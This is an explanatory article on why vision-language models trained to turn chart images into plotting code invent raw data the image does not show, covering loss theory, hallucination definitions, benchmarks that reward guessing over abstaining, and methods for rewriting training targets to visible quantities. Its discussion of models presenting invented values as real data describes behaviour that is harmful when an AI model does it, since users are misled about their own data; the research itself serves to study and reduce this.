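# Hallucination in vision-language models trained to reproduce data an image does not show, and how training targets can be limited to what is visible

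## What a chart image shows and what it leaves out

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes an image, usually with some text, and produces text or code. People use such models to caption photographs, answer questions about scanned documents and draft reports on medical images. To adapt a model to a particular job, developers often use supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on worked examples. Each example pairs an input with the answer the developers want, called the target, and training adjusts the model until it reproduces the targets.

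Vision-language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning that they present something as read from the image when the image contradicts it or doesn't support it. One of several causes is training on targets that contain details nobody could get from the image, which pushes the model to produce such details anyway. Charts are convenient for studying this problem because a chart is made from a dataset by a known computation, so one can work out exactly how much of the data the image preserves. This is far harder to do for a photograph or an X-ray.

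In chart-to-code generation, a model is given only the image of a chart and writes a program that redraws it. This is useful when the original code is gone and someone wants the figure larger or sharper. Niu, Zhu and Che (2026) point out in *What You See Is What You Get* that developers usually build the training data code first. They collect or generate a plotting script, run it to get an image, and keep the script as the target for that image. This method is easy, and the script is sure to reproduce the image. But the script also contains everything passed to the plotting function, even if the image shows little of it. For a box plot, it may list forty measurements when the image shows only a box, a line and two whiskers.

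### Many datasets, one picture

Different data can produce the same chart image. A boxplot, for example, has a box from the first quartile to the third, a line at the median, and whiskers out to the furthest samples within 1.5 box-lengths of the box. For the samples [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], the quartiles are 2, 3 and 4. The box is 2 units long, so the whiskers can reach as far as −1 and 7. Every sample falls inside that range, so the whiskers stop at 1 and 5.

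The list [1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5] gives an identical boxplot, because the values a quarter, half and three quarters of the way along the sorted list are again 2, 3 and 4, and the whiskers again stop at 1 and 5. Adding a marker for the mean would not distinguish the two lists, because both means are 3. Pie charts have the same limitation, since [2, 3, 5] and [20, 30, 50] both give wedges of 20%, 30% and 50%.

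Niu and colleagues describe a program *c* as consisting of visible quantities *o* and hidden variables *z*, which rendering turns into an image, *I* = *R*(*o*, *z*). The image determines the visible quantities, such as the median line, at least approximately. The program also uses hidden variables that the image does not determine, so some other value *z*′ gives the same image, *R*(*o*, *z*′) = *R*(*o*, *z*). A target that contains hidden variables is an undetermined target. Niu and colleagues call this problem latent-observation mismatch and address it by rewriting the targets to state only visible quantities.

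Even when a chart does not show individual data values, it limits what they can be. The boxplot above shows that the data include a 1 and a 5 and nothing outside that range, because whiskers end on actual samples. It does not show how many other samples there are or exactly where they lie.

### Four kinds of loss

Niu and colleagues sort the losses into four kinds across five chart types. The kinds differ a good deal in how much goes missing.

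Some charts, such as boxplots and histograms, aggregate the raw values into a summary. In a histogram with bins from 0 to 10 and from 10 to 20, the samples [1, 4, 12] and [8, 9, 19] both give a bar of height 2 next to a bar of height 1. The image shows the bin edges and bar heights, but not where each value falls within its bin.

Normalisation removes the scale of the data. A pie chart shows each value as a share of the total, so multiplying every value by the same positive number leaves the wedges unchanged. Only the total is missing, and a reader who learns it can calculate the original values from the wedges.

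A 3D scatter plot drawn from one viewpoint loses each marker's depth because projection flattens three dimensions into two. Seen from straight above, a point at height 0 and a point at height 7 land on the same spot if they share the other two coordinates. More generally, if a camera without perspective looks along direction **n**, the points **q** and **q** + *d***n** project to the same place for every distance *d*.

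A contour chart shows a surface only along a few level sets, the curves where a quantity takes a chosen value, like the height lines on a hiking map. Suppose a map has a line every 100 metres and the innermost closed line around a hilltop is the 200-metre one. The summit could be at 210 metres or at 290. It can't be above 300 metres, because the map would then show a 300-metre line, but between the lines the surface can take any shape that stays within the bounds they set.

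Niu and colleagues acknowledge that the list is incomplete. Violin plots, density plots and two-dimensional histograms also show only a result computed from the raw data. Hidden variables can also concern the drawing itself. A program may paint one coloured region and then cover part of it with another, and the image does not show the colour underneath.

Researchers in data visualisation call a change in the data that leaves no detectable trace in the picture a "confuser". *What are Table Cartograms Good for Anyway?* (2021) argues that every visualisation has confusers, so a designer has to choose them to suit the task. In *Designing for Disclosure in Data Visualizations*, Mehta, Kindlmann and Kale (2025) examined 425 examples from 132 research papers and classed 307 as confusers. The most common cause was that the designer had left some columns of the table out of the chart. They warn that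 their corpus, which covers techniques described in papers, does not show how often people use each technique in practice.

Some charts leave data out on purpose. Mehta and colleagues describe a hypothetical biostatistician who must show a drug company that patients fall into clusters without exposing any single patient. A scatter plot would show every record, and a heatmap fine enough to separate the clusters would also isolate individuals. He chooses a contour plot, which outlines the clusters without showing the records. A model asked to turn that plot back into code containing the patients' data would have to invent the data.

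Such requests are routine in chart-to-code training. Niu and colleagues sampled 200 pies and 200 histograms from two public training sets, ChartCoder and ReChartPrompt. The scripts for 183 of the pies (91.5%) passed in values other than percentages, and the scripts for 174 of the histograms (87.0%) lacked explicit bins and weights. Nearly all the boxplot scripts used raw samples. The pie figure may slightly overstate how often the values are unrecoverable, because it is based on the form of the script's input and some pies print their raw values as labels.

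### Contradicted output and unsupported output

The vocabulary for hallucination comes largely from work on text. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. They counted any part of a summary that the article does not support as hallucinated, except for paraphrase and whatever a reader can infer from the article. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) distinguishes intrinsic hallucination, which contradicts the source, from extrinsic hallucination, which adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Many later authors repeat this division.

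For charts, a program that puts the median at 4 when the line sits at 3 contradicts the image. A program that lists nine particular samples behind the boxplot above does not, because those samples fit the picture. But the five samples and countless other lists fit it too, and nothing in the image supports one list over the rest. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023) calls such output "under-determined".

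Whether an output is true is a separate question from whether the input supports it. One article in the summarisation study covers the race for mayor of London without giving the year, and one system's summary added "2016". The year was right, but Maynez and colleagues still counted it as a hallucination because the article did not support it. A correct answer can also contradict the input, as in an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) where the input gives Google's founding year as 2001 and the model answers 1998.

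A raw value that the image does not show is unsupported even if it happens to be correct. If a model sees a pie chart with wedges of 20%, 30% and 50% and writes [20, 30, 50], it is right if those were the original values. But the dataset [2, 3, 5] produces the same pixels, and for that dataset the same answer is wrong by a factor of ten. The model has no basis for answering differently in the two cases, and a user who has only the image cannot tell which one applies. Lucky guesses were also rare in the summaries that Maynez and colleagues had people check, where over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were false as well as unsupported, though the systems dated from 2020 or earlier.

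Some papers define hallucination differently. Rathkopf (2026), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, requires that the output misrepresent the phenomenon it is about, so a correct guess would not qualify. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, keep the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but define them differently. They define extrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with the training data, and content that the input does not support can count as intrinsic. Feng (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, suggests resolving the disagreement by stating in every evaluation the reference used to judge the output. For chart-to-code generation, the natural reference is the image, because the model receives nothing else.

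Whether the numbers in a plotting program count as invented depends on how the program presents them. A program that reproduces a pie chart has to contain some numbers, and [2, 3, 5] draws the pie correctly. Marking them as placeholders that produce the right wedges avoids any claim about the source data. But if they appear under a variable name such as "sales" with no such mark, a reader who edits or reuses the code may well take them for the actual sales figures.

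### Absent information and perception limits

A model can also get a chart wrong because it fails to make out a detail that is there. The two failures can look alike in the output, but they can be distinguished by checking whether two different values could have produced the identical image. If they could, the information that separates them is absent, and neither a better model nor a closer look will recover it. Otherwise the information is present, and failing to read it is a limit of that model's perception.

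Models read pie charts without printed percentages poorly, even though the wedge angles show the proportions. Niu and colleagues tested fine-tuned models on such charts using an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed wedges and wrong ones. The better of two training methods scored 3.52 when a wedge had to match to within 0.1 percentage points, and 57.00 when the tolerance was 2 points. On a pie with a radius of 150 pixels, 2 points correspond to about 19 pixels along the rim, so a model that errs by that much has misperceived information visible in the image.

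The case is less clear at the stricter tolerance, because a tenth of a percentage point is slightly less than one pixel along the same rim. Niu and colleagues note that an image's limited resolution limits the precision of any value read from it. If an axis runs from 0 to 10,000 over 400 pixels, each pixel covers 25 units, so a target of 5,003 includes digits that the picture may not contain. Even when a quantity is visible, the digits beyond the image's precision are hidden variables like any others.

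People cannot reliably judge by eye where that point lies. Mehta and colleagues classed 12 of their examples as "perceptual confusers", in which the data change the picture by less than a person can notice. Software reads pixel values directly and may detect such a change. For instance, drawing programs commonly blend colours along the edge of a shape, and the blend can show the edge's position to within a fraction of a pixel. Matplotlib, a widely used Python plotting library, by default fades the more distant markers in a 3D scatter plot, which reveals some of the depth that projection removes. Niu and colleagues switched the fading off in their 3D experiment, made the markers opaque and rejected layouts in which markers overlapped.

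The evidence is therefore the whole image, including text and incidental details. Some boxplots have notches around the median. By the usual formula, a notch extends on each side of the median by 1.57 times the box length divided by the square root of the number of samples. That is about 1.40 for the five samples above and 1.05 for the nine. A reader could therefore tell the two datasets apart from notched plots, but could not recover the individual values.

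Printed numbers matter more in practice. If "total: 10" is printed beneath a pie chart with wedges of 20%, 30% and 50%, a reader can calculate the values 2, 3 and 5. If the total is 10,000 and the percentages are rounded to whole numbers, a reader can calculate each value to within 50. Some pie charts print the values themselves, in labels such as "Entropy: 0.5". These values are visible, and Niu and colleagues' instructions for rewriting the training targets for pie charts keep them.

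## Why undetermined targets teach a model to invent

A vision-language model writes its answer in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or a few digits. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole script is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Supervised fine-tuning usually adjusts the model to lower its cross-entropy loss, which for one example is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gives to the target script. Measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms, the loss is 0 when *q* is 1, 0.69 when *q* is one half, and 4.61 when *q* is one in a hundred.

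The loss covers every token of the target, including values the model cannot read from the image. The model can still lower its loss on those tokens by learning which values scripts tend to contain. Fine-tuning therefore teaches the model to fill in likely values.

### A part of the loss that training cannot remove

Let *o* again stand for the visible quantities in a script, *z* for the hidden variables and *I* for the image. The model's probability for the target splits into two factors:

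*q*(*o*, *z* | *I*) = *q*(*o* | *I*) × *q*(*z* | *I*, *o*)

Here *q*(*o* | *I*) is the probability of the correct visible quantities given the image, and *q*(*z* | *I*, *o*) is the probability of the script's hidden values given the image and the visible quantities. The split works even for a boxplot script that lists only raw samples, because the samples determine the median and quartiles.

Let *p* be the frequencies with which scripts actually accompany images. The average loss is then

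*H*(*o* | *I*) + *H*(*z* | *I*, *o*) + *D*(*p* ‖ *q*)

*H* is entropy, which measures how unpredictable a quantity is once you know what follows the bar. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the actual frequencies. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. Training changes only the model, so it can lower the loss only by shrinking *D*. The model with the lowest loss gives each script the probability *p*(*o* | *I*) × *p*(*z* | *I*, *o*).

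For a legible chart, *H*(*o* | *I*) is close to zero because the image determines the visible quantities, but *H*(*z* | *I*, *o*) can be large. If a script lists forty samples and nothing predicts the last two digits of each, those digits alone add 40 × ln 100, or about 184 nats. A bigger model or longer training does not reduce that number.

This floor applies to charts the model has not seen. On its training charts, a model can get below the floor by memorising which values went with which image, though this does not help it with new charts. Niu and colleagues gave their models four passes over the data, so those models could have memorised some of the values.

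The same calculation explains why the model doesn't write that the values are not shown. If no target contains such a statement, its frequency in *p* is zero, and the lowest-loss model gives it no probability. Any probability it did receive would be taken from scripts that do occur. A model that reserved 10% for "not shown" would have a loss 0.105 nats higher on every example.

Adding a few targets that mark their raw values as placeholders would help only a little. Suppose one script in ten does this, and nothing in the image indicates which ones do. The model that best fits these scripts then marks its values as placeholders one time in ten and presents invented data as real the other nine.

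### A pie chart with three possible totals

Suppose a pie chart has wedges of 20%, 30% and 50%, and the training scripts for this image use totals of 10, 100 and 1,000 equally often. The targets are then [2, 3, 5], [20, 30, 50] and [200, 300, 500]. The lowest-loss model gives each list a probability of one third, so it always outputs values for a specific total and is right a third of the time. Its loss on that choice is ln 3, or about 1.10 nats, and more training examples don't reduce it.

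No other way of guessing is right more often, since the image is the same in all three cases. A model that put 90% on the total of 100 and 5% on each of the others would also be right a third of the time, but its average loss would be 2.03 nats, because its loss would be high whenever the target used 10 or 1,000. Training therefore moves the model back towards an even split rather than towards leaving the total out.

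The choice of loss affects what an invented answer looks like. If a model output the total as a single number and training minimised the squared error, the best answer would be the mean of the three totals, which is 370. The wedges would then be 74, 111 and 185, values that no script in the training set uses. Someone familiar with the data might notice that they were odd. With cross-entropy, every answer is a list that some real script contains, so a reader can't tell from its form that the model invented it.

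### Hidden data that must still draw the right picture

In the pie example, the invented data doesn't change how the chart looks, but when a chart summarizes many raw samples, invented data can make the visible values wrong. To redraw a boxplot from raw data, a model has to make up samples whose median and quartiles match the box. Niu and colleagues call this extra work latent completion.

Suppose a boxplot summarises 50 normally distributed test scores with a standard deviation of 10, and the median line is at 60. Even if the model works out the correct distribution, centred on 60, and writes 50 independent draws from it, the redrawn median line will typically land about 1.8 points away from 60. This is because the median of *n* such draws varies around the centre by about 1.25/√*n* standard deviations, which is 0.18 for 50 draws. The box is about 13.5 points long, so the error is visible.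 The quartiles typically miss by slightly more, about 0.19 standard deviations. A script that stated the median as 60 would not have this problem.

Histograms behave the same way. If a bar contains 40 of 100 samples and the model draws 100 new samples with the right probabilities, the redrawn bar's height typically differs from 40 by about 5.

The lowest-loss model would avoid these errors, because *p*(*z* | *I*, *o*) covers only samples that fit the displayed statistics. But an actual model writes the numbers one at a time, usually unsorted, and would have to keep track of how many it had placed on each side of the median. For a boxplot without outliers, it could easily avoid this counting by writing five samples, at the whisker ends, the quartiles and the median, which reproduce the plot exactly. However, the training scripts contain long irregular lists, so fine-tuning moves the model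 towards writing those.

How much work this adds depends on the chart. A pie chart adds almost none, but for a 3D scatter plot the model has to write three coordinates that together put the marker on the correct line of sight, and an error in any one of them usually shifts the marker. Niu and colleagues present latent completion as a reason to expect gains from rewriting the targets, but they say it does not guarantee them.

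### Facts that appear once in the training data

The best-known statistical theory of hallucination, from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), concerns language models that answer from memory. The paper studies models after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Pretraining tends to make a model calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, it rains on about 30% of the days when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain.

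Kalai and Vempala consider arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. No rule predicts these, so a model that never saw the fact cannot work it out. They prove that, for at least 99% of possible training sets,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − smaller terms

The share of facts seen once matters because it estimates how much the training data missed. If half the lunches in a large sample appear only once, about half of future lunches will be new. A calibrated model assigns some probability to new lunches, but it cannot distinguish the true ones from the false, and far more are false. The theorem assumes error-free training data and limits how likely any single unseen fact can be.

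Their explanation for why the model doesn't admit ignorance matches the one for charts. They note in passing that a model trained on data without examples of this is unlikely to break off and write that it has no idea.

However, more data affects the two settings differently. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate facts that appear repeatedly, and further data would eventually include many of the missing lunches. A thousand more copies of the pie chart image with their scripts would only teach the model more precisely that each total occurs a third of the time.

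They also set aside the case where the model has a source document, as in summarisation. They see no clear statistical argument that hallucination must occur there, because a filter could compare the output with the source and discard mistakes. This holds for charts too, but a filter that redraws the chart and compares pictures would accept [2, 3, 5] and [200, 300, 500] alike. The filter would have to check whether the image supports a total at all. Without such a filter, undetermined targets do create a statistical reason for hallucination even with the source in view, because inventing values minimises the loss.

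*Innovation* (2026), a follow-up to this work, points out that the theory counts a statement as a fact if it can occur in the documents from which the training data come, whatever its meaning. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only when it produces statements that Wikipedia does not contain. All three lists for the pie chart occur in the training scripts, so none of them is a hallucination. The definition suits a model that recalls text, but it does not address the chart problem, where the question is whether this particular image supports the statement.

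### Errors from valid answers that a model cannot recognise

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the theory to models that answer prompts and may say "I don't know". They compare writing a valid answer with a simpler task, which is judging whether a given answer is valid. The judging test mixes valid answers and random errors half and half. To use a language model as the judge, they count an answer as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. With |*V*| for the number of valid answers, they prove that

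error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

The term *δ* measures miscalibration at that one threshold. They show that if *δ* is not zero, scaling the model's probabilities up or down would lower the cross-entropy, so ordinary pretraining should make *δ* small.

As an example of the bound, suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, of which one is valid and 364 are errors. Each date's probability is 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so every date is classified as invalid. This is wrong for the valid half of the test, so the misjudgement rate is one half. *δ* is zero. The lower bound on the error rate is therefore 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365.

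For arbitrary facts in general, the bound is again roughly the share of examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The figure is approximate because the bound includes a correction of (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* for *N* training examples. The correction is around 0.005 with a billion examples, but around 0.68 with the 19,451 boxplots, histograms and pie charts that Niu and colleagues used for training. The theorem therefore guarantees little for datasets of the size people use for fine-tuning.

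*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, reports that later empirical work largely supports the link between hallucination, facts seen once and calibration. It also states that a perfect predictor trained on unlimited error-free data would not produce falsehoods, but this does not hold when targets are undetermined. In the pie example, the perfect predictor gives each total a probability of one third, so it outputs a wrong total two times out of three.

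The theory does contain a closer parallel, in an example about an old kind of language model that chose each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence with "He", such a model sees only "out of". It cannot know whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, and Kalai and colleagues prove that it errs at least half the time. Their theorem for questions with *C* possible answers, of which one is correct, is

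error rate ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/*C*) × lowest misjudgement rate available to that kind of model

One can apply it to the pie by treating the three source datasets as three situations that the model cannot tell apart. *C* is then 3, and the model can only guess whether a total is valid, so the misjudgement rate is one half. The result is 2 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, which matches the error rate found above. A model can avoid the pronoun error by reading the whole sentence, but no model can avoid this one, because the total is not in the image.

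Applying the theorem this way requires counting the source data as part of the situation, even though they are not in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues judge errors from the prompt and the response alone. They say their framework does not cover context outside the prompt, and they suggest adding it as an extension.

### How scoring rewards guessing

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

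They propose telling the model, in the question itself, the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *t*. A model asked for the total behind the pie chart has a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. With no penalty, guessing earns an average of a third of a point, and abstaining earns nothing. When *t* is 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, so guessing loses an average of a third of a point and abstaining is better.

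Kalai and colleagues' 2026 version includes an experiment on how scoring affects the adoption of a simple remedy. The model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. They tested this with four models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. For Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, but the score that subtracts a point for each error rose from 0.43 to 0.52, which implies that wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the remedy. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the remedy improved the scores of all four models, whether or not the rule penalized errors.

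This argument applies more easily to questions about charts than to chart-to-code generation. Niu and colleagues run each program and score the chart it draws, so [2, 3, 5] and [200, 300, 500] earn the same score, whether or not the total matches the original. A program that left the numbers out would score zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, argues that evaluations encourage guessing but do not directly cause hallucinations. In chart-to-code training, the target causes hallucination more directly than the evaluation does.

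### Imitating an author who knew the data

The person who wrote a plotting script had the data, but a model that learns to reproduce the script does not. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) examines what can go wrong in this kind of imitation when a sequence model, which predicts the next item in a sequence, uses its predictions to choose actions. An expert's actions are evidence of what the expert knew, so a model trained on expert sequences learns to treat actions as evidence. It then treats its own actions the same way, although they give it no new information, an error the paper calls a delusion.

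For the pie chart, a first value of 20 in a training script is good evidence that the total was 100. Later parts of the script may also reflect that total, such as a comment that 100 people answered the survey. A model that has just written 20 will almost certainly go on to write 30 and 50, and may well add the comment too. If the user then asks how many people took part, the script already in the conversation makes 100 the likely answer. That answer looks like an established fact, although the 20 it rests on had only a one-in-three chance of matching the source.

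*Shaking the foundations* proposes treating the model's actions as interventions, meaning choices that carry no information about their hidden causes. After writing 20, the model should still assign equal probability to the three totals. The paper adds that the problem disappears when there are no hidden common causes, and that it may not matter much in many practical domains. It matters little for a script that someone runs once to redraw a picture, but more when later text or analysis builds on the invented numbers.

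### Measured and unmeasured parts of an image

Medical imaging has an older version of the same problem. A scanner takes a limited set of measurements, and software reconstructs an image from them. Different objects can produce the same measurements, and mathematicians call the set of differences between such objects the null space.

If two pixel values are unknown and the only measurement is their sum, 10, the values could be (3, 7) or (4, 6). Each pair is the sum of a part that the measurement fixes, (5, 5), and a part that it does not, (−2, 2) or (−1, 1). To choose between the pairs, the software needs a prior, an assumption about what such images usually look like. In a learned system, the prior comes from the training data.

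*On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (2020) uses this split to map two kinds of error separately. Errors in the measured part can be corrected without knowing the true object, by forcing the reconstruction to agree with the measurements, which rules out (3, 8) in the example. Both (3, 7) and (4, 6) agree with the measurements, so this check cannot distinguish them, and errors in the null space therefore show the effect of the prior.

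The correspondence is exact for 3D scatter plots drawn without perspective, where the null space is each marker's depth along the line of sight. For most other charts it is an analogy, because drawing a boxplot or a pie chart is not a linear operation.

The imaging work also treats anything the data do not stably determine as unmeasured. Digits of a chart value that are finer than the image's resolution are a similar case. Using a prior to fill in the null space can introduce errors into the measured part as well, a trade-off like the one in latent completion.

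### Is a calibrated model really confident?

One might object that the lowest-loss model for the pie chart isn't overconfident, because it gives each total a probability of one third, which is the right degree of uncertainty. The fault would then lie with whoever takes one sample from the model and presents it as the answer.

The objection is right about the probabilities. But a user normally sees a single script containing [20, 30, 50], with no sign that the model could equally have written [2, 3, 5]. Showing token probabilities would help only a little, because almost all the uncertainty about the total appears at the first value, and the model is nearly certain of the rest of the list once that value is written. Spread-out probabilities can also reflect different ways of writing the same thing, which is why Kalai and Vempala define calibration over pieces of information and not over tokens.

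In this example, running the model several times would reveal that its answers disagree. With the two-answer check from the SimpleQA experiment, the model would abstain six times in nine, be wrong twice and be right once. It would give fewer wrong totals, but only a third of the totals it gave would still be right.

The check also depends on varied training scripts. If 80% of them use a total of 100, a program that always picks the most probable token will write 100 on every run. If all of them do, the model will predict 100 with certainty and this part of the loss floor will vanish, even though the image still doesn't show the total. A user whose chart comes from somewhere else will get 100 on every run, whatever the true total is. The spread of a model's answers therefore measures how much the training scripts varied, not how much the image shows.

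Later training may worsen a model's calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that trains the model on scored answers.

### How large the effect is

The derivation describes the model with the lowest possible loss. A real model starts from pretrained weights and trains on a limited number of charts for a few passes, so it may keep some of its earlier tendency to mark values as unknown. It may also learn to invent data and do so on charts or questions unlike those it trained on. Cross-entropy does not determine how strong either tendency will be.

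In theory, undetermined targets need not make a model worse at reading what is visible. The loss separates into a part for *o* and a part for *z*, and a model with enough capacity could minimize both. Any harm to how the model reads visible values must come from the limits of actual training, such as the difficulty of latent completion or the noise that unpredictable digits add to each training step. Targets that state only visible quantities can also have drawbacks. A contour chart may need hundreds of coordinates where a short formula would draw the same curves, and Niu and colleagues found that programs written from such formulas ran more reliably.

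## How chart targets are rewritten to state only what is visible

Limiting a target to what the image shows means replacing the original script with one that draws the same chart without the raw data. Public datasets supply scripts that contain the raw data, and Niu and colleagues rewrote these without the data for boxplots, histograms and pie charts. They generated both versions for 3D scatter plots and contour charts.

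### Where the original scripts come from

In *ChartCoder*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe how they built one of the two datasets in the audit mentioned earlier. They prompted GPT-4o to produce keywords for a subject, make up matching data and write a script to plot it. Every value had to appear in the script so that the script would run without a separate data file. They ran 200,000 scripts, removed faulty charts, such as those with too many tick marks, and kept 160,000 pairs of image and script. For 50,000 of these pairs, they split the answer into steps, so that the model being trained has to write out the chart's data and colours before the full script.

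Countless scripts can draw the same boxplot, and the dataset keeps whichever one GPT-4o wrote. Code is therefore a "lossless" representation of a chart, as Zhao and colleagues call it, only in the direction from script to picture. They also call the match between charts and scripts one-to-one, meaning that each chart has one script as its answer, whereas people can ask many questions about a single chart.

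ReChartPrompt, the other dataset in the audit, starts from charts in research papers, but its targets are also plotting scripts. In the audit, most of the sampled pie charts and histograms and nearly all the boxplots had targets that could not be determined from the image.

Some histogram scripts also call a random-number generator instead of listing samples. Among scripts that mainly draw a histogram, Niu and colleagues found this in 727 of 948 in ChartCoder and 3,429 of 7,675 in ReChartPrompt. Unless such a script fixes the generator's starting point, called the seed, each run draws a different histogram, and the target cannot reproduce its own image. If it does fix the seed, that is one more value nobody can read from the image.

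They left out all these histograms. They also removed duplicate images and scripts that combine several kinds of plot, leaving 10,288 pie charts, 5,137 boxplots and 4,026 histograms.

Banning random numbers in the chart scripts would not have been enough to limit targets to what is visible. *ChartNet*, a dataset on the scale of a million charts, bans them and asks for explicit data, for example with all the values in lists. This makes the scripts repeatable, but a histogram does not show the individual samples in such a list. The instructions for writing questions about the same charts are stricter, and require that each question be answerable from the image alone.

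### Two conditions for a rewritten script

A rewritten script has to meet two conditions. It must draw almost the same image as the original, and its contents must depend only on visible quantities. In the notation used earlier, the original script draws *R*(*o*, *z*), and the new script *c*′ must satisfy

*R*(*c*′) ≈ *R*(*o*, *z*) and *c*′ = *g*(*o*)

where *g* is a fixed rule for turning visible quantities into code. If two datasets give the same picture, the rule gives them the same numbers. The term *H*(*z* | *I*, *o*), the part of the loss that training could not remove, then disappears, because the target no longer contains *z*.

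The rewritten scripts still contain some details that the image does not determine. Niu and colleagues changed each script as little as possible, so arbitrary choices such as variable names and the order of statements remain. These choices don't describe the data, unless a name happens to suggest something about it.

### Boxplots, histograms and pie charts

For these three chart types, Niu and colleagues first ran the original script and recorded the numbers behind what it drew. They then gave the script and the numbers to DeepSeek-V4, a large language model, and told it to replace the raw data with those numbers. The model was only supposed to find where the data entered the plot, not to calculate anything. Finding that place can be hard when a script first passes the data through loops, dictionaries and tables.

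For the boxplot of the samples 1 to 5, the change looks like this:

```python
# before
ax.boxplot([1, 2, 3, 4, 5])
# after
ax.bxp([{"med": 3, "q1": 2, "q3": 4, "whislo": 1, "whishi": 5, "fliers": []}])
```

Matplotlib's `boxplot` function computes the statistics from samples, while `bxp` draws a box from statistics given in the script. These five statistics are the median, the two quartiles and the two whisker ends. "Fliers" are outliers, which a boxplot draws as separate points, so their values are visible and stay in the target. If the original has a notch or a mean marker, the new script includes its position too. The nine-sample list from earlier, [1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5], produces the same line of code.

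A histogram script becomes a list of bin edges and bar heights:

```python
# before
ax.hist([1, 4, 12], bins=[0, 10, 20])
# after
ax.hist([0, 10], bins=[0, 10, 20], weights=[2, 1])
```

For each bin, the new script gives Matplotlib one stand-in value at the bin's left edge and a weight that sets the bar's height. If the original showed densities or running totals instead of counts, the weights are the heights shown in the picture. Other parts of the chart may also have used the raw samples. In one example from the instructions, the original script calculated the median from the samples and drew a vertical line there. The line is visible, so the new script states its position, 2.4, and drops the samples.

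Pie charts need the smallest change:

```python
# before
ax.pie([2, 3, 5])
# after
ax.pie([20.0, 30.0, 50.0])
```

The new values are percentages, whatever the original total was. They have one decimal place if the chart prints no numbers, and they match the printed digits if it prints percentages. If the chart prints the raw values, the script keeps them.

Copying the printed digits can lose visible information, because the wedges of a pie chart can show a proportion more exactly than rounded labels do. For the data [1, 2], labels rounded to whole numbers read 33% and 67%. Using those figures in the new target moves the boundary between the wedges by a third of a percentage point, or about 3 pixels on a pie with a radius of 150 pixels.

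The instructions also require variable names to stay the same, so a script that began with `sales = [2, 3, 5]` would become `sales = [20.0, 30.0, 50.0]`, with nothing to mark the new numbers as percentages. A name such as `sales_percent` would make this clear.

### Pixel positions in 3D scatter plots

For a 3D scatter plot, the visible quantity is where each marker's centre appears in the image. Niu and colleagues have the model write two numbers per marker, giving how far across and how far down the image it lies, each as a fraction of the image's size. Matplotlib needs three coordinates to draw the marker, so a fixed program, which they call a lifting compiler, works them out:

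```python
# before
points = [[-0.729, -0.149, 0.061]]
# after
points = lift_uv_to_xyz(ax, [[0.367, 0.453]])
```

The compiler first converts the fractions to pixels. It then reverses the scaling of the axes to find each marker's position on the plane onto which the camera projects the scene. It gives every marker the same depth, that of the point (0, 0, 0), and then reverses the projection to turn the position and depth into *x*, *y* and *z*.

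The marker above appears 220 pixels from the left edge of a 600-pixel image and 272 from the top. From the camera angles, the compiler would put it at about (−0.60, −0.33, 0.16). That is about 0.24 units from the original point along the line of sight, so it looks the same from this camera. The positions have three decimals, and a thousandth of the image's width is 0.6 pixels, so the target is about as precise as the image.

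The compiler places every marker on a single plane facing the camera. It doesn't recover the missing depth, so the points would appear as a flat sheet if the chart were rotated. The script also runs only where the compiler is installed, because the model writes a call to the compiler rather than the compiler itself.

Niu and colleagues gave each marker in the training data a random depth, so that its visible position would not help predict the depth. They generated 15,000 charts, all with the same camera and axis limits. A chart from elsewhere could have any camera angle, and the script would have to set that angle correctly before calling the compiler.

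The compiler can also work with a model that has had no special training. Niu and colleagues prompted GPT-5.6 to write the two-dimensional positions of the corners in a 3D chart and the connections between them. The compiler turned these into a chart that matched the picture better than when the model wrote the 3D coordinates directly, but this is a single example.

### Contour lines as lists of points

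A script for a contour chart normally contains the heights of the whole surface, and Matplotlib works out where the lines go. The rewritten script contains the lines:

```python
# before
ax.contour(X, Y, Z, levels=[0.5, 1.0])
# after
ContourSet(ax, [0.5, 1.0], paths)
```

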